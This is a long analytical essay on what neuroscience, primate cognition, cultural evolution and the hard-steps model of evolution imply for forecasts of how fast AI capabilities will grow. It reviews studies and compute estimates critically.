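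The claim that cortical neurons *explain* intelligence is much less secure than the claim that the two tend to go together. Herculano-Houzel also suggested that ability might rise exponentially with the number of neurons, or jump once the number passes a threshold. Almost any difference between two species could fit a relationship that flexible. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues note that a whale's cortical neurons branch less elaborately than a giraffe's and may spend much of their energy producing heat, so equal counts might not mean equal ability.

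Machine learning offers better evidence than this claim does about whether AI will become more capable simply by getting bigger. Developers can enlarge a neural network while keeping its design fixed, whereas species that differ in neuron number also differ in body size, wiring and way of life. The comparison between birds and primates could be more useful, because it bears on how many different designs can produce intelligence, and that doesn't depend on whether people have 67 or 86 billion neurons.

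## What makes humans more capable than chimpanzees

Arguments for a fast takeoff often rest on the premise that a small change to the brain made humans far more capable than chimpanzees. Whether that is right depends on what changed. Human brains may have more of the same cortex, or they may have gained a new ability such as language. People may also owe most of their abilities to knowledge passed down by earlier generations. All of these could be partly true, but they give a forecaster different reasons for or against expecting a sudden jump in AI.

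Writers also mean different things by "more capable". *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum discussion about AI, starts from the fact that chimpanzees are cleverer than leopards but don't dominate them, and are sometimes killed by them. A moderate lead in intelligence evidently isn't enough for control. Humans control other species as societies, and our species spent more than nine-tenths of its existence without farms or writing. So an explanation of why one person outthinks one chimpanzee may not explain why people build cities.

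### More of the same cortex

The cortex looks fairly similar from one area to the next under a microscope. In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that it consists of one small circuit repeated many times. He had found two decades earlier that neurons in a narrow column, running from the surface of the cortex to its base, tend to respond to the same thing. He suggested that every column processes its input in the same basic way, and that the source of an area's signals determines whether it handles vision or touch. If so, evolution could make a more intelligent animal just by adding columns.

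*Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex* (Dean, Corrado and Shlens, 2012) lists as separate hypotheses that the cortex runs a single algorithm on many different inputs, and that a design which scales up well can explain the mental differences between humans and apes. Neither implies the other, though people often treat them as one claim. Every area of the human cortex could run the same algorithm, and that algorithm could be better than the one chimpanzees have. Or the cortex could be a patchwork of specialised circuits, all of which got bigger. Mountcastle compared areas within one brain, while the takeoff argument needs a comparison between two species.

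The size of the difference between human and chimpanzee brains depends on the measure. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, an average human brain weighs about 1,400 grams and a chimpanzee's about 390, a ratio of 3.6. The review's only count of cortical neurons in a chimpanzee, from a single female, is 7.4 billion. The three human averages are between 1.4 and 2.8 times that number.

The same review also reports brain weights from 900 to 1,720 grams among 1,130 adults. Sex, height and age account for part of that range, but people with small brains and people with large ones differ far less in ability than humans and chimpanzees do. Someone who thinks size alone matters could reply that all humans are above some threshold and all chimpanzees are below it. That may be true, but they would then have to explain what changes at the threshold.

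The genetic evidence supports this explanation better. In 2020, Michael Heide and colleagues gave marmoset fetuses ARHGAP11B, a gene that only humans have, and the fetuses grew a larger and more folded cortex. A small genetic change can therefore add a lot of cortex. The researchers ended the pregnancies before birth, so nobody knows whether the extra cortex would have made the marmosets smarter.

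### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

People who think the cortex is uniform usually cite an experiment on ferrets. Researchers operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the auditory thalamus, which normally relays signals from the ears to the auditory cortex. The thalamus then relayed visual signals instead. In retellings on AI forums, the auditory cortex developed into a working visual system.

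*Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) compared four rewired ferrets with three normal ones. In a normal visual cortex, each cell responds best to edges at a particular angle, and cells that prefer similar angles sit together in an orderly map. The rewired auditory cortex also had cells like this, and by the paper's measure they were tuned as sharply as ordinary visual cells. The recordings covered 42 cells in one area and 48 in the other, enough to rule out a large difference in sharpness but not a small one. In two normal ferrets, the auditory cortex did not respond to the images.

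The map was cruder than the one in normal visual cortex, though, with larger and less regular patches. It had 1.1 "pinwheels", points where all the preferred angles meet, per square millimetre, compared with the normal 4.5. The long-range wiring was between that of auditory and visual cortex. The new input had changed the tissue a great deal, but the tissue limited how far the change could go.

A separate experiment tested what the animals could see. The researchers had rewired one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. They then destroyed the normal visual pathway on the rewired side and showed the ferrets lights that only the new pathway could detect. The ferrets still treated them as lights. They could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though less sharply than with normal vision. After the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory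 cortex, the ferrets mostly stopped detecting those lights but still detected sounds.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept these results but think people have misread them. They argue that detecting a light is simple and that the behavioural tests didn't require the ferrets to use the map of angles. This slightly understates what the ferrets did, since telling stripes apart takes somewhat more than detection. But their main point is good: auditory and visual cortex may have been alike to begin with. They found it in the original paper, which suggested that primary sensory areas "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality". Nobody knows whether the experiment would have worked if the visual input had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which people use for planning and which has a different structure.

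Makin and Krakauer conclude that cortex never takes on a truly new function, even early in life. This helps the case for uniformity as much as it hurts it. If auditory cortex could process images without learning a new kind of computation, then it already shared one with visual cortex. Under either reading, the ferret experiments are evidence that the sensory areas have something in common, but they provide very little evidence about the areas that most plausibly separate people from apes.

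Experiments that move the tissue itself have similar results. Sur's review *Cortical Development* (2015) describes how surgeons grafted visual cortex from rat embryos into the touch area, where it grew "barrels", the clusters of cells that normally serve a rat's whiskers. The graft did this only if they moved it early. After about the sixteenth day of gestation, it was already committed to connecting with the visual thalamus. Embryonic cortex is therefore flexible for only a few days, and even then within limits, because genes start dividing it into areas before any signals from the senses arrive.

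The human cases that forecasters cite are weaker evidence than the ferret experiments. Blind people's visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, and in one experiment magnetic pulses to the back of the head doubled their reading errors. But pulses there caused more errors than pulses over the part of the brain that feels the reading hand, which Makin and Krakauer treat as a warning sign. Later work found that such pulses also disrupt how blind people process the meanings of words, so the errors may have had nothing to do with touch. Some children who lose language areas on the left side of the brain use the matching areas on the right. Those areas already help with language in healthy people, so these cases show that the brain has a partial backup for language, not that any piece of cortex can do any job.

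### One algorithm or twenty

The best-known case against uniformity is *The atoms of neural computation*, a short essay by a psychologist, a neuroscientist and a computer scientist (Marcus, Marblestone and Dean, 2014). They wrote that after nearly four decades there was still no consensus on whether a standard cortical circuit exists. In the accompanying *Frequently Asked Questions*, they suggested that the cortex performs diverse computations and listed ten candidates, including recognising things quickly, holding something in mind, putting events in order and "variable binding". Variable binding means tying a placeholder, such as the subject of a sentence, to a particular word. They doubted that a uniform design could account for the cortex of simple mammals, let alone for language.

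Byrnes, whose takeoff argument starts from a uniform cortex, replied in a 2020 post, where he went through the list and explained how one algorithm might do each job. He later noted at the top that he had written the post early in his study of neuroscience, that it contains a number of mistakes and confusions, and that he keeps it online only for historical interest. He still believes the cortex is more or less uniform, but anyone who cites the post as an answer to Marcus and colleagues is relying on a post he no longer stands behind.

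A better answer came from one of the essay's authors. In 2016 Karnofsky, then running Open Philanthropy, was writing about transformative AI and wanted to say that the brain might use only a small number of basic algorithms. He asked Adam Marblestone whether that was still an open question. Marblestone and Karnofsky (2016), in *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky*, separate three claims that the word "uniform" tends to cover. Marblestone ranked them from least to most plausible:

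- All areas of the cortex perform the same computation.
- All areas learn by the same rule, but end up performing different computations.
- All areas communicate in the same way, but may learn and compute differently.

Developers train nearly all neural networks with the same learning rule, yet the networks end up doing very different things. So a list of ten different computations is evidence against a common computation, but hardly any evidence against a common learning rule. Marblestone suspected that the brain might combine one powerful learning rule with many different training goals. He agreed with Karnofsky that the question was open, but said that a "small" number of algorithms might mean 20 rather than one. He also expected cortical areas to be like hands and feet, which grow from related genetic programs with meaningful differences. Nobody then had a detailed wiring map comparing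 different areas of cortex, so these were all educated guesses.

Researchers have since learned to sort neurons by which genes are active in them. In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues did this for two distant areas of mouse cortex, one for vision and one for planning movement. The two areas shared nearly all their types of inhibitory neuron, but most types of excitatory neuron, the kind that carries signals over long distances, appeared in only one area. In 2023 Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues compared eight areas of human cortex. All eight contained the same 24 broad classes of cell, but in quite different proportions, and the primary visual cortex was the most unusual.

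Supporters of cortical uniformity can interpret different proportions of the same cells as adjustments to one basic circuit, while sceptics can argue that different long-range neurons do different things. Cell types alone won't settle this disagreement, because gene activity doesn't show what a circuit computes. But they do make it hard to defend the strictest form of Mountcastle's proposal, that the circuit is identical everywhere.

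Another 2023 study by Jorstad's group is more useful for the takeoff argument because it compared one area of the temporal lobe across humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and two kinds of monkey. The great apes had largely the same cell types in similar proportions, and just a few hundred genes had a pattern of activity found only in humans. This suggests that, at least in that area, the human cortex is an enlarged and adjusted ape cortex rather than a redesigned one. Those few hundred genes could still matter a great deal, especially if they affect how neurons connect.

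### Language as the missing piece

Perhaps humans gained one new ability that made their other abilities more useful. Language is the obvious candidate. Chimpanzees gesture and call to one another, but they don't combine signs into an unlimited range of sentences.

Some of the brain wiring used for language looks different in humans and chimpanzees. The arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that links areas for producing and understanding speech, is well developed in people and much reduced in chimpanzees. The human brain is also slightly twisted, with one side pushed forward relative to the other. Scans of 91 people and 78 chimpanzees showed this twist only in the people. But other supposed signs of language are older, and much of the layout was apparently in place before anyone spoke. The *planum temporale*, an area that helps people understand speech, is usually larger on the left in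 humans, as it is in all the great apes.

Apes can also learn more language than their wild behaviour suggests. In a 1993 study by Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues, a bonobo called Kanzi responded correctly to 72% of 660 spoken requests, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. Many of the requests were odd enough that he was unlikely to have heard them before. Kanzi never learned to hold conversations, though, while the girl presumably did within a year or two. So he could follow simple sentences without having whatever lets children learn much more language.

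Whether language came from one change or many affects how likely a fast takeoff is. The gene FOXP2 once seemed to support a single change. People with a damaged copy have trouble speaking, the human version differs from the chimpanzee version in two places, and in 2002 researchers reported signs that natural selection had recently spread the human version through our species. Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues looked again in 2018 with a more diverse set of genomes and found no such signs. The earlier result seems to have come from the mix of people in a small sample. FOXP2 still matters for speech, but it now gives little reason to think that one mutation brought language.

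Some linguists have argued that language must have appeared in one step, because its central operation, combining two items into a larger one, can't half exist. Bart de Boer and colleagues tested this in 2020 using the mathematics of how mutations spread. A mutation with a huge benefit is likely to take over once it appears, but such mutations are extremely rare. De Boer's team calculated that many small steps were more probable. Their result depends on how rare one thinks big improvements are, and a linguist who believes only one step was possible could reject the comparison. Still, the result removes the impression that biology favours a single step.

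### The same tests for apes and toddlers

Esther Herrmann and colleagues published the largest direct comparison in 2007. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, picking the larger of two amounts and choosing the right tool. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze, using a pointing gesture and copying a solution. The results were:

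| Group | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The children were ahead on only one of the two kinds of task, which counts against the idea that human brains are simply better at everything. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people have evolved special skills for learning from others, and that these skills appear early and make people's other abilities possible.

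The tie on physical tasks is easy to overinterpret, because the toddlers had years of brain growth ahead of them and many of the apes were much older. An adult human would beat a chimpanzee on nearly all ten physical tasks. The study shows that the social advantage comes first. We would expect this if people get most of their other abilities by learning from others, but also if social skills just happen to mature sooner.

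Frans de Waal and other primatologists objected in 2008 to the way the team had tested the apes. The children were tested by their own species with a parent nearby, while the apes, many of them orphans in sanctuaries, faced a human through a barrier. Humans ran the physical tasks too, so an unfamiliar tester can't be the whole explanation. But social tasks depend on reading the tester, so a chimpanzee that finds people hard to read would do worse on those tasks in particular.

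In 2011, Jamie Russell and colleagues compared apes from ordinary zoos and laboratories with apes that people had raised with constant communication. The second group did better, especially at communication, and scored much like the children in the 2007 study. That group was small, and apes raised this way are also more used to being tested, but the result suggests that a good part of the social gap between apes and toddlers came from how each grew up.

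A third problem is that the tests may be too blunt to pick up real differences. In 2012, Vanessa Schmitt and colleagues gave the same set of tasks to baboons and long-tailed macaques, which did about as well as the apes on most of them despite having far smaller brains. This could mean that brain size matters less than people think, but blunt tests seem the more likely explanation. That would also make the tied scores of chimpanzees and children weaker evidence that their abilities are equal.

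### Ayumu's memory for numbers

In one memory test, a young chimpanzee seemed to outperform university students. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported in 2007 on three young chimpanzees and their mothers at Kyoto University, all of whom had learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the hardest test, five numerals appeared briefly before white squares covered them, and the participant had to touch the squares in the right order from memory. When the numerals stayed on the screen for 650 milliseconds, five-year-old Ayumu and nine university students were both right about 80% of the time. At 210 milliseconds, which is too short to move the eyes around the screen, the students fell to about 40% while Ayumu stayed at 80%.

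Ayumu, a young chimpanzee, had practised the working-memory task far more than the students he was compared with. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns trained two people on the task, and both matched his accuracy at the shortest exposure. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reached the same conclusion the following year. The samples are tiny, but two people are enough to show that humans can do it. It is still impressive that a young chimpanzee performs about as well as a practised adult human, and this fits the idea that apes are not far behind us in every basic mental skill. But there is no longer good reason to say that chimpanzees have better working memory than people.

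People still repeat that claim though the evidence no longer supports it, partly because it suits a good argument. A commenter in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, summarising a book by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, repeats both it and a claim that chimpanzees are better than people at games where the best strategy is to be unpredictable. The research on games came from the same Kyoto institute and used six chimpanzees.

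### Culture that accumulates

Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* gives the fullest version of the cultural explanation. He argues that people dominate the planet because they copy one another well enough for useful knowledge to build up over generations. No individual could have invented most of what people rely on. European explorers, with the same brains as everyone else, repeatedly starved in places where local people lived comfortably. Culture then changed the body. Once people learned to cook and grind their food, for instance, they could get by with smaller stomachs, which left more energy for larger brains that could absorb more culture.

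In 2004 Henrich set out a simple model of how knowledge builds up. Everyone in a group tries to copy its most skilled member. Most copies fall short of the original, but a lucky or inventive learner occasionally does better, and that person becomes the one to copy next. The average change in skill from one generation to the next is then

change in skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

where *N* is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how much the copies vary. A bigger group has more chances of producing an exceptional learner. Skill grows only if

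*N* > e^(α/β − 0.577)

A group needs about 620 people to maintain a skill with α/β of 7, and about 4,550 if α/β is 9. In a smaller group, the skill slowly decays even though nobody has become less intelligent.

Henrich used the model to explain Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Its population of perhaps 4,000 had much simpler tools than people on the mainland, and archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools that later ones didn't. If he is right, human technology depends on the size of the network of people who maintain it as well as on the quality of individual brains.

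In 2016, Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that the model links population size to technology only under implausible conditions, such as everyone being able to identify and copy the single best person. They also argued that the evidence from archaeology and living hunter-gatherers doesn't fit the model, since toolkits seem to depend more on how harsh and risky the environment is. Henrich and colleagues disputed their reading of the evidence. The criticism substantially weakens the claim about population size, but has less effect on the broader claim that knowledge accumulates, which nobody seriously doubts.

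People can also improve things they don't understand. In an experiment that Maxime Derex and colleagues published in 2019, volunteers adjusted weights on a wheel to make it roll faster down a track, and each person saw the last settings of the one before. By the fifth person in the chain, the wheels were much faster, but the volunteers understood the physics no better. The task had only a few things to adjust, though, and it would be harder to develop something as complex as a rocket this way.

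Other critics doubt that culture of this kind is special to humans. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported in 2024 that none of 66 chimpanzees given access to a peanut machine for three months worked out the three steps needed to get the peanuts. After the researchers trained one animal in each group, 14 others learned to do it. So chimpanzees can learn skills socially that they fail to invent, but they don't seem to keep building one such skill on another indefinitely.

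The strongest form of the cultural explanation goes too far. One commenter in the same forum discussion holds that individual humans and chimpanzees are about equally intelligent and that the whole difference lies in imitation. In the 1930s and 1940s, two American couples raised infant chimpanzees at home like children. One of them, Viki, learned to say only about four words. Growing up in a human culture is plainly not enough to produce human abilities, so something in the human brain must make it possible to absorb that culture. Henrich agrees, since in his account genes and culture evolved together. He disagrees with people who credit brain size mainly about what the brain evolved to do.

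On balance, culture best explains the gap in power between the two species. It also explains why the gap grew so late, since people with modern-sized brains lived for well over 100,000 years before farming. But culture doesn't explain why human children can learn so much of it. A larger cortex, better social learning and language probably all helped, and no experiment so far has separated their effects.

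### What each explanation would mean for AI

| Explanation | What it suggests about AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| More of the same cortex | Making existing systems bigger should keep making them more capable | Circuits that people need for reasoning and chimpanzees lack entirely |
| A new ability such as language | One missing component could bring a sudden jump, at a time nobody can predict | Signs that the ability came from many small changes over a long period |
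| Accumulated culture | Learning what people already know brings a large gain once, and progress then depends on adding to it | An AI that becomes broadly capable without learning from anything people have made |

Brain size is the easiest explanation to check against AI's record. Suppose that three times as much cortex turned something like a chimpanzee into a human. In Cotra's framework, tripling the size of a neural network multiplies the computation needed to train it by seven to nine. Effective compute has recently grown 10.7-fold a year, so an increase of that size takes ten or eleven months, and developers have gone through the equivalent of six or seven triplings since GPT-3. AI has become far more capable in that time, but progress has mostly followed a fast trend, without a single step comparable to the one from ape to human. The comparison is loose, because much of the growth came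 from better algorithms. Still, it suggests that if size alone explains the human jump, AI is already getting the same benefit gradually.

If language was the decisive ability, language models already have it. Anyone who expects another jump has to argue that there is another equally important ability that neither humans nor current AI systems have. There may be one, but we can't estimate how likely that is from the comparison with chimpanzees.

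Pope argues against a human-scale jump in AI capability on the grounds that AI systems get the knowledge in human culture from the start. The commenter who summarised Henrich called this a "culture overhang" and noted that a language model built in 1950, without the internet to train on, might not have been able to do much. Developers could test part of this argument by training a model only on text from before some date and seeing how many later discoveries it can make.

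But Henrich's own model is less reassuring about what happens next. People lose skills because they copy each other imperfectly. Copies of an AI system are exact, so α is zero and even the smallest group should keep improving. Group size matters little, since a thousand times as many copies adds only about 6.9β to the gain in each generation. The length of a generation matters much more, and for software it could be days instead of decades.

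The model also assumes that learners can tell who is best. AI developers can identify the best performer far more reliably in programming and mathematics than in open-ended work. So if the cultural explanation is right, a fast takeoff depends mostly on how well AI systems can recognise when they have made an improvement. Researchers can measure this ability without further evidence about chimpanzees.

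## Whether evolution shows that intelligence is easy to produce

The comparison with chimpanzees covers only the last few million years of evolution, but a broader argument uses the whole history of life. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too. Moravec argued this way in 1976 and compared AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it.

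Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, break the argument into steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, human intelligence is not very hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it is not very hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably succeed before long.

Nobody in this debate disputes the first step, and Shulman and Bostrom grant the fourth. The third requires some confidence in engineers, which has to come from outside biology. There is some reason for that confidence because, as Shulman points out in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, people can fairly easily produce some things that are hard for evolution to produce, such as fire and nuclear fission. But this advantage may vary a lot from one problem to another.

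Shulman and Bostrom attack the second step, which looks the safest. Suppose that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Anyone who wonders how hard it was to evolve must live on one of the rare planets where it did, and will see exactly what we see. This is an *observation selection effect*, in which only people for whom things turned out a certain way can see the evidence. Sonar doesn't have this problem, because we could have lived on a planet without it. If sonar were very hard to evolve, we would expect to live on such a planet, so finding it on Earth is good evidence that it isn't very hard to evolve.

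### Two rules for reasoning from your own existence

How much this matters depends on an unsolved problem in philosophy, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. God creates 10 people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and 1,000 if it lands tails. The problem is how likely heads is, given that you find yourself in one of the first 10 rooms.

Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, here everyone in the rooms. You start with a 50% probability of heads. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, you had only a 1% chance. Finding yourself in one of those rooms therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 100 and raises the probability of heads to about 99%.

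The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more people in your position. Tails therefore starts out 100 times as likely as heads. Your room number then favours heads by the same factor, which brings the probability of heads back to 50%.

Applied to evolution, the two rules give wildly different answers. Take a random member of the group of evolved intelligent beings, and that being will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, whether this is common or almost impossible. The likelihood ratio is 1, so our existence tells us nothing. Under self-indication, intelligence evolving on most living planets would mean about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many beings like us, and the likelihood ratio is about that large. No fossil could outweigh it. (The rule doesn't favour intelligence that evolves as quickly as possible, since we arrived late and see no aliens.)

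Many people find it suspicious that self-indication settles an empirical question almost regardless of the evidence. It also makes you certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like you, if you gave that idea any chance at all. But self-sampling's answer can depend on which group of observers you choose. A forecaster who starts at even odds and thinks either rule might be right could reasonably apply a likelihood ratio of 3, based entirely on philosophy, and end up around 75% confident that intelligence is not very hard to evolve.

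### Crows and octopuses

Even under self-sampling, biology can provide evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. The selection effect guarantees that we will find one intelligent lineage on our planet, our own, but it doesn't guarantee a second. If an ability evolves outside the ancestry of people on either 1% of the planets that have people or all of them, finding it outside our own ancestry on Earth favours "all" over "1%" by 100 to 1.

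Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system, yet octopuses evolved to use tools and communicate visually. Crows split from our line about 300 million years ago. A crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without being trained to. Elephants, which split from our line about 100 million years ago, may be about as clever as non-human great apes. So evolution produced fairly clever animals several times once simple nervous systems existed.

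Shulman gives three ways to read this. Human intelligence may also be easy to evolve from a worm. Or it may be easy to evolve the intelligence of a crow or an ape, but reaching human intelligence from there may take one very unlikely step. Or the shared ancestor may have happened to have a nervous system that was easy to extend. Such luck could be hard to notice. Eyes, for example, evolved many times in very different forms, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins, and some of the controlling genes, that the common ancestor already had.

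The third possibility seems the least worrying for AI. Artificial networks already write essays and computer programs, so engineers have apparently not needed to repeat whatever luck produced the first neurons. The second is harder to dismiss. No other living species has human-level abilities, though that may be because humans got there first. Shulman and Bostrom note that our species took over the role of dominant tool-user and outlived every other hominid, so an intelligent species might usually have no equals even if such species evolve easily.

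Animal intelligence may also not be a step toward human intelligence. A chess program beats people at chess, but nobody can extend it into a general thinker, and an octopus brain might be limited in the same way. The animal evidence makes it unlikely that getting from a worm's intelligence to a crow's was extremely hard, but it is weak evidence about how hard it was to get from a crow's to a human's.

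### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter tried to infer from the timing of human evolution how long intelligence usually takes to evolve. Humans appeared when the Earth was about 4.5 billion years old, and he assumed that it would stay habitable for about 10 billion. He saw no reason why the time evolution takes should be related to the Sun's lifetime, so it would be an odd coincidence if the two were usually similar. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, and that we live on one of the rare planets where it happened in time.

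He supposed that the delay comes from a few *hard steps*, each of which usually takes longer than the whole habitable period. Imagine planets that stay habitable for 6 billion years. Intelligence requires two steps in order, and the first takes 60 billion years on average and the second 600 billion. The chance that both happen in time is roughly

0.1 × 0.01 × ½ = 1 in 2,000

where the half is there because the steps must come in the right order. On the planets that succeed, the first step comes after about 2 billion years on average and the second after about 4 billion, even though the second is ten times harder. Each step has the same tiny chance in every million years, so any two dates in the right order are about equally likely, and their averages divide the time into equal parts.

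Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the general rule. If *n* hard steps all happen within a habitable period *T*, then

average date of step *m* = *m* × *T* / (*n* + 1)

Individual dates vary a lot around these averages. Scientists now expect the Earth to stay habitable for only another billion years or so, which makes *T* about 5.6 billion years. Humans arrived with 1.1 billion years left. If the earlier gaps were about that long, there were around four hard steps.

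The model makes a large number of hard steps unlikely. The chance that the last of *n* steps comes as early as ours did is (4.5/5.6)ⁿ, which is about 21% for seven steps and 1% for 20. Two recent hard steps are also very unlikely. If there were five hard steps and the last one produced humans, the chance that another fell within the 6 million years since our split from chimpanzees is about 0.5%. Shulman suggested that there might therefore be little warning between AI at the level of a mouse or a chimpanzee and AI at the level of a human, which fits Yudkowsky's hominid argument.

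But counting steps doesn't measure how hard they were. In the example above, making the second step a million times harder would make success a million times rarer but hardly change the dates on the planets that succeeded. The model is therefore compatible with one almost impossible step between apes and people. It is also compatible with an early dead end, in which nervous systems usually evolve quickly but in a form that can't support much intelligence, and then crowd out better forms. That would make success rare without affecting the timing.

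### Oxygen instead of luck

Geologists and biologists mostly ignored Carter's model for decades. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) proposes that there may have been no hard steps. It examines the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, animals, and humans. People think these steps were unlikely mainly because each seems to have happened only once.

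An evolutionary step that seems to have happened only once may have happened more often. Algae and plants got their chloroplasts when an ancient cell absorbed a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this was unique. Then they found that an amoeba had absorbed a bacterium in much the same way about 100 million years ago. Only three species of this kind are known, and if they had died out long ago, nobody could tell from fossils that the step had happened twice. A step can also happen only once because the first species to take it leaves no room for others, as may have happened with humans and Neanderthals.

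The other half of the proposal explains why humans arrived so late. Mills and colleagues estimate that humans need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level, based on the highest places where people live permanently. The atmosphere has reliably had that much for only about 400 million years, the last 9% of the Earth's history. Carter had found it hard to think of a reason for intelligence to have been delayed, and this is a good one. But the oxygen came from photosynthesis, which is one of the candidate hard steps. If either photosynthesis or the slow build-up of oxygen was a matter of luck, the evolution of humans was still improbable. Mills and colleagues accept this and present their proposal as a testable alternative, not a refutation.

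Hanson, who had developed Carter's model in the 1990s, replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* on Overcoming Bias. He granted that any one of the steps might have had to wait for the right environment, but objected that the new account leaves several facts unexplained. The great changes in the history of life are spaced roughly evenly, and the time the Earth has left is about as long as a typical gap. The hard-steps model predicts both, and without it he considers the second a remarkable coincidence. He also thinks the universe is too empty for intelligence to be common, and estimates that a civilisation visible from far away appears about once per million galaxies.

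The even spacing is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. The hard-steps model predicts equal gaps only on average, and the gaps on any one planet should be fairly uneven. Mills and colleagues find that the longest gap between the five candidates is only two or three times the shortest. If the three middle dates fell at random between the first and the last, the four gaps would be that even only about one time in ten. The gaps may be this even partly because of how people choose the candidates. Watson, for example, requires them to be well spaced and rejects several early transitions for being too close together. If people use spacing to pick the steps, they can't also count it as evidence for the model.

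Hanson's point about the empty universe is better, but it depends on how thoroughly people have searched. Mills and colleagues say that most scientists who search for alien signals aren't puzzled that they haven't found any, because they have searched so little. Hanson replies that if intelligent life is common, some huge obstacle must stop it from spreading, and that they should say what it might be.

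Other scientists keep proposing new versions. Watson combines the two sides, with a hard biological step setting off a planet-wide change that takes hundreds of millions of years. These delays use up much of the available time, and he ends up with two or three hard steps. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) conjecture that two steps were very hard, the genetic code and symbolic language, because in each case a code is useless without something to interpret it, so the code and its interpreter must develop together.

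A forecaster shouldn't treat any of these models as settled. Mills and colleagues expect oxygen-rich atmospheres to be common on Earth-like planets of the right age, while Watson expects almost none, so telescopes may eventually help decide between them. The models agree that our ancestors probably passed at most one hard step after they split from chimpanzees, but they disagree about whether there was one, which is the more important question for AI.

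### What it would take to rerun evolution

In a second version of the evolutionary argument, engineers rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power this would take. They put the number of insect neurons alive at any time at about 10²⁴, raised this to 10²⁵ to allow for other animals, and imagined simulating a billion years of their activity in one year. Their estimate ranged from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, although their own inputs put the lower end nearer 10³⁴. Even 10³¹ was far beyond the best supercomputer of the time, which reached 10¹⁶. They thought engineers could be much more efficient than nature, but couldn't say whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

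Cotra's evolution anchor of 10⁴¹ FLOP in total is a calculation of the same kind. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) objected that it counts only what neurons do. Rerunning evolution would also require simulating the world that neurons respond to, just as a Go program has to keep track of the board. He didn't know how detailed that world would need to be. The video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, while a whole planet with a realistic atmosphere might need more than any supercomputer can provide.

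In her report, Cotra had discussed the computation needed to simulate the environment and thought it would probably be less than the brains required. One of Sempere's readers supported her with a calculation. Her estimate allows 10²⁵ FLOP for the brains in every simulated second. Adding half as much again for the environment would give each square metre of the Earth's surface about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which is plenty for the physics of a video game. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, calculated that running Minecraft's hardware for a billion years would take only 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and a model of the atmosphere 4 × 10²⁹. Both are negligible compared with the 10⁴¹ FLOP in Cotra's estimate.

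Those figures are for one shared world, though. If each of Cotra's 10²¹ worms needed surroundings as detailed as a game of Minecraft, the total would be 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, fifty million times her estimate. One blogger estimated that a simulation at the level of atoms would take 10⁶⁰. It seems unlikely that worms need that much detail, and Shulman and Bostrom thought an artificial world designed to reward abstract reasoning would work better than a copy of nature. But nobody knows how simple the world could be, and Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours on the question before giving up. Sempere himself suggested only a small change to most people's forecasts, of between 0.1% and 10%.

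Ahuja and Schmidt then used a different method, suggested by Ege Erdil, which estimates how much computation the Sun's energy could have powered on Earth. The Earth receives about 4 × 10²⁴ joules of it a year. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Erdil started from that limit, made large allowances for nature's inefficiency, and got 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical limit with the efficiency of a human body or brain, reasoning that the average joule of sunlight surely powered less computation than a joule in a person. This gave upper limits of about 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure, and best guesses of around 10³⁷ to 10³⁸.

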